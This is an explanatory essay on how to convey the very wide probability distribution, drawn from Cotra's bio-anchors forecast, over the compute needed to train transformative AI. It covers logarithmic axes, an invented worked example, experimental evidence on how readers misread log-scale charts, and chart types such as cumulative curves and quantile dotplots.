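# Communicating a wide probability distribution over the compute needed to train transformative AI

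## What the distribution says and why it is hard to convey

Training a modern AI system consists mostly of a huge number of multiplications and additions, used to adjust the system's parameters, the internal values that determine its behaviour. Researchers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model, excluding those used to run it afterwards.

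Some forecasters use this count to think about transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. They ask how much compute it would take to train such a system, and then when somebody could afford that much. Nobody knows how much it would take, so they give a very wide probability distribution instead of a single number. Ajeya Cotra produced the best-known one in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, she said it spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

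An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so two OOMs make a hundred, twelve make a trillion, and 22 make ten billion trillion. Written as exponents, these differences look smaller than they are. The figure 10^35 (many forecasters type 1e35) stands for a one followed by 35 zeros, and 10^36 looks almost the same although it is ten times as large. Even careful writers lose track of the exponents, and an error that would be obvious in a salary is easy to miss. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history at about 10^41 FLOP. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay that otherwise audits her forecast closely, gives the figure as 10^45, which is ten thousand times as much.

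Readers can also confuse FLOP, which is a total, with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is a speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, draws this distinction in its 2022 visual guide to Cotra's work. Her central estimate for the human brain is about 10^15 FLOP/s, which comes to roughly 10^24 FLOP over thirty years. A reader who mixes up the two figures is wrong by nine OOMs.

The probabilities are also hard to convey because they are subjective. Nobody can train transformative AI a thousand times and count how often 10^35 FLOP was enough. When Cotra gives 30% to a hypothesis, she reports how strongly she believes it after reading, estimating and arguing with colleagues. Another informed person can say 15% without having made an arithmetical mistake. Subjective probabilities must still follow rules, such as adding up to 100%. A forecaster with a long record can also check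 whether about 70% of the things she called 70% likely happened, but a single forecast about a single event can't be checked this way.

### The algorithms of a fixed year

The compute needed to train a given capability falls over time because researchers find better algorithms. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the best image recognition model of 2019 needed about 44 times fewer training FLOP than AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network, to match its performance. An estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI therefore has to specify a date. Cotra asks how much it would take with the algorithms and architectures of 2020. She notes that the distribution for later years would put more probability on smaller amounts.

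Forecasters are not always consistent about which year's algorithms their estimates assume. Tom Davidson, who built on Cotra's work at Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2023 that his median was 10^36 FLOP "using 2020 algorithms", meaning he thought the true requirement was equally likely to be above or below that figure. A results page of the interactive model accompanying his work gives the same figure for 2022 algorithms. His estimate is for AI that can do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, a slightly different target from Cotra's.

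How much the year label matters depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, which compounds to a factor of 1.7 over two years and is negligible here. Alexander cites a later estimate from Epoch AI of a threefold gain every year, which compounds to a factor of nine over two years, almost a whole OOM. The label matters more by 2026. Six years at threefold a year come to a factor of about 730, so a requirement of 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms would be about 10^32 with those of 2026, and a reader given "10^35" without the year could be wrong by a factor of several hundred. At Cotra's slower pace, the 2026 requirement would be 2 × 10^34.

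Forecasters handle this with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a stated base year. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* calls the raw count "physical FLOP" to distinguish it from effective compute. At a threefold gain per year, a training run of 10^27 physical FLOP in 2026 counts as about 7 × 10^29 effective FLOP on a 2020 base. Only the effective figure can be compared with a requirement stated for 2020 algorithms. It is also the less certain figure because, as Alexander reports, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress differs by about an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks.

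The distribution covers only the compute used in training. A trained model also uses compute whenever it runs, and developers can get better results by using more of it then, for instance by letting the model reason in steps before it answers, or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. Davidson thought in 2023 that this could matter a great deal. He reasoned that if nobody could train human-level AI by about 2035, there would by then be enough hardware to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best existing models, and that using this hardware to improve their results could bring the automation of AI research forward. He guessed that this alone might shorten the wait by about five years if his estimate of 10^36 was right. Alexander, looking back from 2026, finds a kink around 2024 in the trend in the length of task that AI systems can complete, links it to compute used at run time,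 and points out that Cotra was not measuring that parameter.

A distribution over required training compute describes only one route to transformative AI, and one input on that route. Cotra told Filan that a lack of data or suitable training environments might hold developers back even if they could pay for the computation. A collection of specialised systems might also transform the economy before anyone trained a single model able to do it alone.

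### How Cotra arrived at her distribution

No one had trained a transformative model, so Cotra had no data on how much computation it takes. She turned to biology for reference quantities, which she called anchors, reasoning that the human brain is proof that general intelligence is possible and that some process must have done the computation to produce it. Her six hypotheses range from the computation of one brain growing to adulthood to the computation of all animal evolution. Between these are one hypothesis based on the size of the genome and three about brain-sized neural networks.

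She made a separate distribution over training FLOP for each hypothesis. She then set the probability below 10^23 FLOP to zero and reduced it by progressively less between 10^23 and 10^27. DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, AlphaStar, had taken about 10^23 FLOP and around a million dollars to train, and she argued that if so little were enough for a transformative model, some company would already have built one. These reductions removed about 30% of the probability under the human-lifetime hypothesis and about 10% under the neural-network hypothesis requiring the least compute, and barely changed the others.

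She then set the weights, which she called subjective and which drew most of the criticism. She gave 5% to the human lifetime, 20%, 30% and 15% to the neural networks with short, medium and long learning horizons, 10% to the genome and 10% to evolution. The remaining 10% is the chance that even evolution's amount would fall short. She thought 25% was defensible for this share but did not see how anyone would defend 50% or more. One of her reasons was that, by her estimates, AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than evolution did in one second, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons.

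The weights roughly locate the middle of the mixture. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome hypotheses together hold 35%, so the halfway mark falls within the medium-horizon hypothesis, which Epoch AI's guide centres on about 3 × 10^34 FLOP. The hypotheses overlap, which blurs this a little, and people who use the distribution usually put its median near 10^35. (The same guide swaps the 20% and the 15%. Anyone who rebuilds the mixture from it will get a median slightly too high.)

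Cotra also tested how much her choice of weights mattered, and found that weighting all the hypotheses equally gave much the same median date for transformative AI. When Filan pressed her on the early end, she agreed that the probabilities for the next five or ten years came out quite different. This is awkward because she had also told him that her organisation cared most about the early end. In a distribution like this, the median can be fairly stable while the early tail, which people want to act on, depends on a few judgment calls.

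### Uncertainty inside the model, and doubt about the model

The 22 OOMs measure how unsure Cotra was about the answer if her framework is sound. They don't include doubt about the framework itself. When Filan asked her which of the two uncertainties was bigger, she said she thought the doubt about the framework was considerable but smaller than the uncertainty within it. She said her personal distribution was somewhat wider than the one her model produced.

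Several readers objected to this. Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, argued that Cotra entered quantities such as the pace of algorithmic progress as single fixed values, which made her forecast of dates overconfident however wide its compute distribution was. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* calls the report the most useful work its writer had seen on the subject, but doubts that the report's arguments should narrow anybody's uncertainty by much. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, criticized such models for having many free variables and, more seriously, for forecasting only the end point, with no milestones on the way, so that nobody can test them against the past.

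Barnett and Besiroglu estimated a similar quantity with a different method. They used scaling laws, empirical formulas for how a language model's error shrinks as its compute grows, to estimate how much training a model would need before an expert could no longer tell long stretches of its writing from a human's. They treat the result as a soft upper bound, reasoning that a system could be transformative without being a perfect mimic. The first doubts they list are about the formula, which other researchers had fitted to one kind of model and one dataset and which might have the wrong shape. This distribution and the earlier one are both very wide, and each is conditional on a method that might be mistaken.

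Cotra allowed for this by widening the curve. That helps only partly, because a wider curve still has exact percentiles, and a reader cannot tell from its width how much comes from unknown inputs and how much from distrust of the whole approach. Davidson did better by saying how little he trusted his probabilities about how fast AI will improve once it can do a fifth of cognitive tasks, which he could not have conveyed by changing the probabilities themselves. He called them "not robust", meaning that new arguments could easily move them a lot and that in hindsight he would probably find them unreasonable even given what he knew at the time.

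### What has happened to the forecast since 2020

Cotra's headline date, around 2050, now looks too late. Alexander still calls hers the landmark forecast of its period, but writes that the date no longer seems plausible. Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 by her *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). In December 2023, Hobbhahn added a note to his critique that put his own median at 2030 or earlier.

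Alexander attributes most of the error to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Citing a 2025 review by John Crox, he reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Their estimates of spending and hardware prices were close. Cotra had written in 2020 that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

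On this account, the distribution over required compute still holds, and only the estimate of how fast the world would reach those amounts was wrong. Alexander supports this with Crox's recalculation, in which Davidson's model with updated growth rates gives human-level AI in 2030, in line with current opinion. A critic replied in *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* that estimating the requirement was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

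Neither side can show that it is right, because nobody has yet observed how much compute transformative AI takes to train. Agreement with current opinion is weak support, since current opinion is itself a forecast, and Alexander allows that the anchors may have done well by luck. The errors in the growth rates are documented, but the evidence so far on the compute requirement concerns only the low end of the range. Developers have gone through several orders of magnitude that Cotra's hypotheses once covered, without producing a transformative system. Her distribution is still the most fully documented of its kind, but it is a poor forecast to quote in 2026.

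### Known points on the scale, and a worked example

OpenAI's GPT-3, the state-of-the-art language model when Cotra wrote, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which many writers round to 10^23. Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 in 2022. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26. That estimate is a year old, and larger runs have probably followed.

An invented distribution, which I'll call the worked example, makes it easier to see how the rest of the scale relates to these points. It is not anyone's forecast. In it, the base-10 logarithm of the FLOP required with 2020 algorithms (the exponent when the FLOP is written as a power of 10) follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 5. The curve peaks at 10^35 FLOP, and about two thirds of the probability lies between 10^30 and 10^40. The centre and width resemble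 those of Cotra's distribution, but the shape is much simpler than her mixture of six hypotheses.

| Point on the scale | Training FLOP | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 1 |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 |
| Grok 4 (2025, estimate) | 5 × 10^26 | 1,700 |
| Worked example, 10th percentile | 10^28.6, or 4 × 10^28 | 130,000 |
| Worked example, median | 10^35 | 330 billion |
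| Worked example, 90th percentile | 10^41.4, or 2.6 × 10^41 | 850 million billion |

A good presentation should leave the reader knowing the centre of this distribution, which has to be the median. The arithmetic mean is useless here because a few extremely large values dominate it. In the worked example, the mean is about 10^63.8 FLOP, and the chance that the true requirement is that high is about four in a billion.

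The reader also needs to know the spread. The 80% interval, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, runs from 10^28.6 to 10^41.4, nearly 13 OOMs. A range of 22 OOMs, like the one Cotra mentioned to Filan, would cover about 97% of the probability. The most likely factor-of-ten range, centred on 10^35, has a probability of only 8%, so "about 10^35" is very probably off by more than a factor of three, even though it is the best short answer available.

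The tails matter because people plan around them. In the worked example, about 5% of the probability lies below Grok 4's physical compute count. Converting that count to effective compute, at a threefold gain per year, raises the share to about 12%. Since Grok 4 has not transformed the world economy, a forecaster who held this distribution in 2020 would by now have to redistribute most of that share over higher values, much as Cotra did with AlphaStar.

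Readers most easily lose track of the leftover probability, because it has no place on the scale. The worked example has none. Adding 10% and shrinking everything else proportionally to make room would move the median from 10^35 to about 10^35.7 FLOP, a fivefold increase. No finite number of FLOP would then reach the 90th percentile, so an accurate 80% interval would have no upper end.

All of these figures are rough. Choosing a standard deviation of 4 instead of 5 would raise the 10th percentile from 10^28.6 to 10^29.9, about nineteen times as much compute, and no measurement could show which to use.

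## The logarithmic axis and how people read it

On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. Suppose the worked example's axis is linear and runs from zero to the 90th percentile, 2.6 × 10^41 FLOP, across a screen 2,000 pixels wide. Each column of pixels covers about 1.3 × 10^38 FLOP. The first column holds 73% of the probability, and GPT-3, Grok 4 and the median all fall inside it. The right half of the screen covers only a factor of two and holds about 1% of the probability.

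Zooming in doesn't help, because if the axis ends at the median, half of the probability is off the chart, and the first column still holds about half of what remains.

A logarithmic axis places each amount according to its exponent. If it starts at 10^20 and allows one centimetre per OOM, GPT-3 sits at 3.5 cm, Grok 4 at 6.7 cm, the median at 15 cm and the 90th percentile at 21.4 cm. Equal distances represent equal factors, so each centimetre to the right multiplies the compute by ten. The step from 10^34 to 10^35 adds 9 × 10^34 FLOP, and the next step, which looks identical, adds ten times as much. The point midway between 10^34 and 10^35 is about 3.2 × 10^34, although someone reading the axis like a ruler would put it at 5.5 × 10^34. The axis has no zero, because each step to the left only divides by ten.

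### What the change of axis does to the curve

Forecasters usually draw a distribution as a density curve, in which the area over a range gives the probability of that range. The curve's height is the probability per unit of the horizontal axis, so it depends on the unit. The unit is a single FLOP on a linear axis and one OOM on the logarithmic axis, where the worked example peaks at about 8% per OOM.

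To convert one curve into the other, call the required compute c and its exponent x, so that c = 10^x. A narrow range of exponents, of width dx, corresponds to a range of compute of width dc = c × ln 10 × dx, where ln 10 is about 2.303. Both ranges describe the same possibilities and must have the same probability. If f is the density per OOM and g the density per FLOP, then g(c) dc = f(x) dx, which gives

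g(c) = f(log10 c) / (c × ln 10).

Dividing by c moves the peak to the left. At 10^34 FLOP the bell curve is only 2% lower than at 10^35, but the divisor is ten times smaller, so the density per FLOP is almost ten times higher. The density per FLOP keeps rising to the left until the bell curve is falling at a rate of tenfold per OOM. For a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, that happens at an exponent of m − s² × ln 10. In the worked example, the exponent is 35 − 25 × 2.303, or about −22.6, so the curve over FLOP peaks at far less than one operation, even though the chance of a requirement that low is less than one in 10^30 under this distribution.

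The mean moves the other way. Its exponent is m + s² × ln 10 / 2, which is 35 + 28.8 = 63.8. Most of the mean comes from amounts around 10^92.6 FLOP, which are again less likely than one in 10^30. Cutting the curve off at 10^50 would discard about 0.1% of the probability and lower the mean to 10^46.7. Nobody has a reason to prefer one shape of curve to another that far out, so the mean mostly reflects the choice of formula.

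Taking a logarithm preserves the order of amounts, so it also preserves percentiles and the probability of any given range. If half of the probability lies below an exponent of 35, half of it lies below 10^35 FLOP.

| Summary of the worked example | Calculated from the exponents | Calculated from the FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10^35 | 10^35 |
| 10th and 90th percentiles | 10^28.6 and 10^41.4 | 10^28.6 and 10^41.4 |
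| Mean | 10^35 | 10^63.8 |
| Peak | 10^35 | 10^-22.6 |

A forecaster can therefore quote the median, other percentiles, and the chance that the requirement lies below a named amount. "The average" is unsafe because it could refer to either of two numbers 29 OOMs apart, and "the expected compute" is no better, since statisticians use "expected" for the mean. "The most likely value" is worse because its two meanings are nearly 58 OOMs apart. People who say it usually mean the peak on the logarithmic axis, which marks the most likely order of magnitude. That peak equals the median in the worked example because a bell curve is symmetrical, but it may not in a lopsided mixture such as Cotra's.

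The formula also matters when drawing the chart, because the setting that makes the horizontal axis logarithmic in many plotting programs moves the points sideways without changing their heights. If someone calculates the density per FLOP and then switches to a logarithmic axis, the curve falls steeply from left to right, and the area under it no longer gives probabilities.

### Reading values off the axis

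During the COVID-19 pandemic, newspapers showed logarithmic graphs to millions of people, and several groups of researchers tested whether readers could understand them. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed about 2,000 US residents a curve of total American deaths up to mid-April. Roughly half saw it on a logarithmic vertical axis and the rest on a linear one. The researchers then asked in which of two roughly week-long periods deaths had increased more. According to their blog post on the experiment, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), 40.66% of the logarithmic group answered correctly, compared with 83.79% of the linear group. Both groups were about equally confident.

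The logarithmic group did far worse on a similar question about an invented disease, where nobody could rely on the news. Romano and colleagues' published regression coefficients imply that about 10% of that group answered correctly, compared with 92% of the linear group. Random guessing would have beaten 10%, so these readers must have consistently applied a wrong rule, most likely the one that works on a linear axis.

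A later experiment at Vilnius University found people using that rule. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) reports that 95 students, about half in foreign languages and half in computer science, answered questions about invented case counts in three countries. The logarithmic axis had labels at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and one point lay halfway between the labels for 100 and 1,000, at a value of about 300. Only 42% of the students shown the logarithmic graph chose 300, and many of the rest chose 500. Of those shown the linear graph, 86% read the same value correctly. With the logarithmic graph, computer science students chose 500 more often than language students (62% against 31%), but with about two dozen people in each group, that gap could be chance.

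Professional scientists misread logarithmic axes too. Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *Logarithmic Scales in Ecological Data Presentation May Cause Misinterpretation*, found at least one logarithmic axis in 22% of the papers *Ecology* published in 2015. In a survey that 623 members of the Ecological Society of America completed, they found that misconceptions were common. *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!*, an account of the project from inside the team, adds that age, gender and career stage made no difference, and that respondents' confidence was unrelated to their understanding. Heckler, Mikula and Rosenblatt (2013), in *Student accuracy in reading logarithmic plots*, found that most of the engineering students they tested had trouble reading values correctly from simple logarithmic graphs, often because they unknowingly treated the scale as linear.

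### Predictions and opinions

The evidence is more mixed when readers have to extend a curve into the future. In the American experiment, on average, the logarithmic group predicted 71,250 deaths for a week later and the linear group predicted 63,429. Both groups overshot the true figure of 54,256, the logarithmic group by more.

Ryan and Evers (2021), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments* (first circulated as *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*), also concluded that the logarithmic scale makes predictions less accurate. But in each of their first two studies, of 266 and 403 online workers, their preregistered analysis showed no significant difference. The effect appeared when they trimmed extreme answers more heavily and analysed each person's predictions together. They give sensible reasons for the change, but a result is weaker evidence when the analysis was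 chosen after seeing the data. Their next study, of 891 people, supports their conclusion better, because predictions three days ahead were less accurate on the logarithmic scale for all four countries shown.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* starts from the idea that steady exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which people can extend by eye. In the Vilnius experiment, 96% of students shown a logarithmic graph correctly judged which of two other countries an early outbreak would come to resemble, compared with 60% of those shown a linear graph. However, the logarithmic group then overestimated the number of cases about three days later, while the linear group underestimated it. *Is my visualization better than yours?* concludes that the logarithmic scale is worse for describing what a graph shows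 but better for seeing where growth is heading, which would explain part of the disagreement among earlier studies.

It is less clear whether the axis changes people's opinions. Romano and colleagues reported that it affected how worried people were about the epidemic and their views on closing businesses and wearing masks. But the experiment was randomised, so the unadjusted comparison between groups is the most reliable evidence, and it shows no significant difference on any of the four policy questions and a borderline one on worry. The policy differences appear only after adjustment for other answers, including whether respondents had understood the graph. Because the scale itself affects understanding, this adjustment can produce differences that the scale did not cause.

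Ryan and Evers have better evidence of an effect. In one of their surveys, people who saw the linear graph rated the growth of the epidemic at 5.3 on a seven-point scale, and people who saw the logarithmic graph rated it at 4.48. Their ratings of danger were much closer, at 5.85 and 5.67.

A Canadian experiment found no such effect. In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) showed 2,500 people a linear graph, a logarithmic graph or no graph, and asked whether they supported the instruction to stay at home and when they expected to return to work. The three groups gave essentially the same answers. Sevi and colleagues suggest that people had already made up their minds or seen plenty of graphs of both kinds. Since seeing a graph made no difference compared with seeing none, the experiment had little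 chance of detecting an effect of the graph's scale. It also did not test whether people could read the graphs.

### What carries over to a probability curve

The COVID-19 experiments used time series, with dates along the bottom and a logarithmic count up the side. A chart of required compute has the logarithmic quantity along the bottom and probability up the side. The survey of ecologists came a little closer to this, because it plotted animal populations against distance from the edge of a habitat, and the distance axis could be logarithmic too. A compute chart shows no growth for readers to extrapolate, so the results on prediction and perceived danger have little bearing on it. The errors in reading values probably carry over, because finding a point between two labels is the same task on either axis. This is an inference, since none of these researchers tested a probability curve.

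Most of them favour adding a linear graph or using one instead of a logarithmic graph. Romano and colleagues want the media to use linear graphs, or at least to show both scales, and the abstract of *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment* recommends a linear graph beside the logarithmic one. This remedy won't work here, because a linear graph of this distribution would show a single column of pixels and be otherwise blank.

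Teaching people to read logarithmic graphs helps somewhat. Ryan and Evers showed some participants a video of one minute and 45 seconds explaining these graphs and showed others a painter at work. The explanation reduced the effect of the scale on perceived growth and danger but didn't remove it. In another of their studies, participants read an explanation of linear and logarithmic graphs at the end, and only 43% could then identify the main feature of a logarithmic graph.

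The Vilnius students then saw two slides of instruction and answered the same questions again, using graphs with more labels and gridlines. On the point halfway between 100 and 1,000, the computer science students with the logarithmic graph improved from 35% correct to 89%, but the linguistics students only from 50% to 58%. The added labels and gridlines may have helped too, so it is unclear how much the explanation contributed. The strongest evidence comes from Heckler and colleagues, who gave engineering students online exercises of 10 to 20 minutes several times in a semester. These students became far more accurate than a comparison group without practice and kept the skill a month later. Few readers of a forecast will do exercises like these. A short note beside the chart is still worth including, but it will probably help readers with some mathematical training most.

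### Labelling the axis

Closely spaced labels reduce the error when a reader mistakes a logarithmic axis for a linear one. Suppose a reader makes this mistake with a point halfway between two labels. If the labels are 10^30 and 10^40, the reader will read the point as 5 × 10^39 instead of 10^35, which is too high by a factor of 50,000. The error falls to a factor of about 160 with labels every five OOMs, about five with labels every two OOMs, and less than two with a label at every OOM. The mistake matters far less on a COVID-19 graph, whose labels are usually only one OOM apart.

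Logarithmic graphs often have small tick marks between the powers of ten, which bunch together towards the upper end of each interval and help readers see that the scale is not linear. According to the Vilnius paper, earlier work by Heckler's group indicates that people are more likely to read the scale as linear when these marks are missing. A chart that spans 25 OOMs has hardly any room for them. The remaining ticks, one for each power of ten, are evenly spaced like those on a ruler, so the chart needs a line of text to say that each step is ten times the one before.

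Some charts label the axis with only the exponents, such as 30, 35 and 40, and title it "log10 FLOP". Calling Bullshit's *Logarithmic scales*, a page from a course on misleading uses of data, warns that a reader who misses the word "log" will get a completely wrong idea of the scale, whereas labels written as powers of ten are hard to overlook. Bytnerowicz, Quebbeman and colleagues, who were on the team that surveyed the ecologists, designed the survey around the hypothesis that labels such as −1, 0 and 1 would mislead readers more than 0.1, 1 and 10.

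Plain numbers can also be misread. A referee who recommended rejecting that team's paper thought an axis running from 1 to 100 metres ran from 10^1 to 10^100 metres, apparently by mistaking the labels for exponents. Plain numbers are impractical for required compute anyway, because the median alone would need 36 digits.

The axis labels can realistically be written as 10^35, as 1e35 or in words. 10^35 is the most familiar form because it is taught in school, but the raised exponent can be lost when someone copies the text, leaving "1035". 1e35 copies correctly and suits people who program, but other readers may not understand the "e" or may take it for the mathematical constant. None of the experiments described here compared these forms or used amounts anywhere near this size, so the case for using 10^35 on the axis is based on its familiarity.

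Writing the numbers in words avoids the notation, and "a hundred billion trillion trillion" at least sounds enormous. But these names are too long for an axis, and they are hard to compare because a larger number can have a shorter name. Ten times that amount, for example, is "a trillion trillion trillion".

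## Curves, intervals and dots: charts of the distribution itself

After labelling the axis, the forecaster has to decide what to draw along it. The density curve in the worked example shows at a glance where the centre is, that the distribution is symmetric, and that the probability falls gradually on both sides, with no sharp cutoff.

Probabilities are harder to get from this curve. To find the chance that 10^30 FLOP would be enough, the reader has to judge what share of the total area lies to the left of 10^30. That share is 16%, but it is hard to tell from 25% by eye. The curve's height at 10^30, 4.8% per OOM, gives only the approximate chance that the requirement lies within half an OOM of 10^30.

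A cumulative curve gives these probabilities directly, because its height at any amount is the chance that the requirement is no greater than that amount. In the worked example, the height is 16% at 10^30, 50% at 10^35 and 84% at 10^40. Subtracting 16 from 84 gives a 68% chance that the requirement lies between 10^30 and 10^40. The reader can also start from a probability, going across from 10% on the vertical axis to the curve and then down to 10^28.6. But the most likely region is where the curve is steepest, which is harder to see than a peak.

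### Ibrekk and Morgan's experiment

*Graphical Communication of Uncertain Quantities to Nontechnical People* (Ibrekk and Morgan, 1987) compared nine displays of an uncertain quantity. It asked well-educated people with little or no technical background for the quantity's mean, the chance that it exceeded a given value, and the chance that it fell between two values. According to *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015), which later used the same method, the questions concerned weather forecasts, such as the chance of more than 2 inches of snow or of between 2 and 12 inches.

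No display was best for every question. A cumulative curve on its own severely misled some people about the mean. A rusty knowledge of statistics didn't improve people's answers, and even those with a good basic knowledge did worse than Ibrekk and Morgan would have liked. Pending further experiments, Ibrekk and Morgan recommended drawing a cumulative curve directly above a density curve, with the same horizontal scale and the mean clearly marked on both.

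The finding about the mean matters much less for required compute than for snowfall. A cumulative curve has no visible feature at the mean, so people probably read the median at the halfway height instead. That can be a mistake with snowfall, but the median is the better summary of required compute. The questions about ranges matter more here, because people planning around the forecast want to know how likely the requirement is to exceed a budget or fall between two budgets. The recommended pair of curves still makes sense if the median replaces the mean.

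Later work adds a reason not to use a density curve alone. *Visual communication of uncertainty in continuous distributions* (Marcus, 2014) tested displays on knowledgeable but not necessarily technical readers. Only the highly numerate answered factual questions better with a cumulative curve or a quantile plot, which shows the value at each percentile, than with a density curve or a box plot. Among people asked to predict the range of future forecasters' estimates, those who saw the density curve gave the narrowest ranges. A wider range isn't necessarily more accurate, but a display that leads people to think of a narrow one is a poor choice for a forecast spanning 13 orders of magnitude.

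It helps to print a few probabilities, such as "16% below 10^30", on whichever curve the forecaster chooses, so that readers don't have to read them off the vertical axis. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) warns that the pattern in a graph can distract people from the numbers, and that some readers lack the skills to use graphs at all.

### What people imagine inside a bare range

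An interval bar is much simpler. For the worked example, it is a line from 10^28.6 to 10^41.4, labelled as the 80% interval, perhaps with a mark at the median. Bars take little space, so a forecaster can stack several to compare forecasts. But a bar doesn't show how the probability is spread along the line, so readers make their own assumptions about it.

People shown a range differ in how likely they think the values inside it are. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found substantial variation across three studies, whether the range described an outcome or a probability. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment by Dieckmann's team in which people saw a range and chose one of three shapes for the distribution inside it. Roughly as many people thought all the values were equally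 likely as thought the central ones were more likely, and a few thought the extremes were more likely. Adding a best estimate and a confidence level made people less likely to choose the flat shape or the one that favored the extremes.

The evidence is mixed on how numeracy affects the shape people infer, so a forecaster can't assume that a technical audience will imagine the right one. In that experiment, more numerate people tended to choose the peaked shape. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021) cites another study with a similar pattern, in which most people inferred something like a bell curve and the less numerate inferred a flatter one. But *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* reports that highly numerate people were more prone to infer a nearly flat distribution, even though their estimates were more accurate overall.

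If a reader spreads the 80% evenly over the range, the size of the error depends on the scale they have in mind. Spreading it evenly over the exponents, from 28.6 to 41.4, gives a 19% chance that the requirement is below 10^30, close to the correct 16%. Spreading it evenly over the amounts of FLOP puts nearly all of it near the top of the range and gives an 87% chance that the requirement exceeds 10^40, when the correct figure is 16%. None of these experiments used a logarithmic range, so we don't know how common this second reading would be. But people often read logarithmic axes as linear, so the risk is serious, and a forecaster should at least mark the median at 10^35 to prevent it.

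Readers' motives may also affect the shape they imagine inside an ambiguous range. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) found this effect in two studies. According to the *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, the effect remained after the researchers allowed for numeracy and reasoning ability, but a graph showing the correct shape weakened it and in one instance eliminated it. People disagree strongly about how soon transformative AI will come, so a bare range of compute lets each side imagine most of the probability at the end it favours.

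### Twenty dots

A quantile dotplot replaces the area under a density curve with dots that a reader can count. To make one with 20 dots, the forecaster cuts the distribution into 20 slices of 5% each and puts a dot at the middle percentile of each slice, so the dots sit at the 2.5th percentile, the 7.5th and so on. In the worked example, the lowest dot falls at 10^25.2 FLOP and the next at 10^27.8. The forecaster then stacks nearby dots. Here is the result on its side, with each stack covering 2.5 OOMs:

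| Required training FLOP | Each dot is a 5% chance |
|---|---|
| 10^25 to 10^27.5 | ● |
| 10^27.5 to 10^30 | ● ● |
| 10^30 to 10^32.5 | ● ● ● |
| 10^32.5 to 10^35 | ● ● ● ● |
| 10^35 to 10^37.5 | ● ● ● ● |
| 10^37.5 to 10^40 | ● ● ● |
| 10^40 to 10^42.5 | ● ● |
| 10^42.5 to 10^45 | ● |

Of the 20 dots, three lie below 10^30, ten below 10^35 and seventeen below 10^40. These counts give probabilities of 15%, 50% and 85%, within about a percentage point of the exact values. The bell shape is still visible.

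*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018), the best test of this display, analysed the decisions of 408 online workers choosing when to arrive at a bus stop. Each worker saw one of ten displays and made up to 40 decisions, seeing the outcome after each one. They earned more for time well spent and lost money for waiting. By the end, people with a 50-dot plot made choices worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average, about five percentage points more than people who saw only a single predicted time. Their choices were also more consistent. Cumulative curves did nearly as well as the 50 dots, while density curves and interval bars did worse than both.

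The cumulative curve in this experiment sloped downwards because a rider wants to know the chance that the bus hasn't come yet. The equivalent for compute is the chance that a given amount would be enough, which a rising curve shows.

These results don't fully carry over to compute forecasts, because the workers got better with practice. Fernandes and colleagues report that decisions with the best displays improved by about five percentage points over the session. A reader of a compute forecast sees one chart once, and may wait decades for the outcome. An earlier experiment they describe is closer to this situation, because it only asked people to read probabilities off the display. It found a smaller benefit, with the spread of people's estimates lower by a factor of about 1.15. The advantage over density curves disappeared when the plot had too many dots, probably because people stopped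 counting and judged the area instead.

A plot with too few dots doesn't show the tails. The person making the chart chooses how many dots to draw, as *Subtleties of discretized density plots* explains. In the worked example, there is a 2.3% chance that the requirement is below 10^25 FLOP. A 20-dot plot has no dot in that range and a 50-dot plot has one, so 50 dots are better for readers who care mainly about the early tail.

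### Random draws shown one at a time

Another way to avoid areas is to animate the distribution. A hypothetical outcome plot shows one random draw per frame, so for the worked example a vertical line might appear at 10^37, then at 10^31, then at 10^36. Half of the jumps between successive frames would be larger than 4.8 OOMs, a factor of about 60,000. The animation conveys the width more vividly than a static chart does, and readers need no statistical knowledge to understand it.

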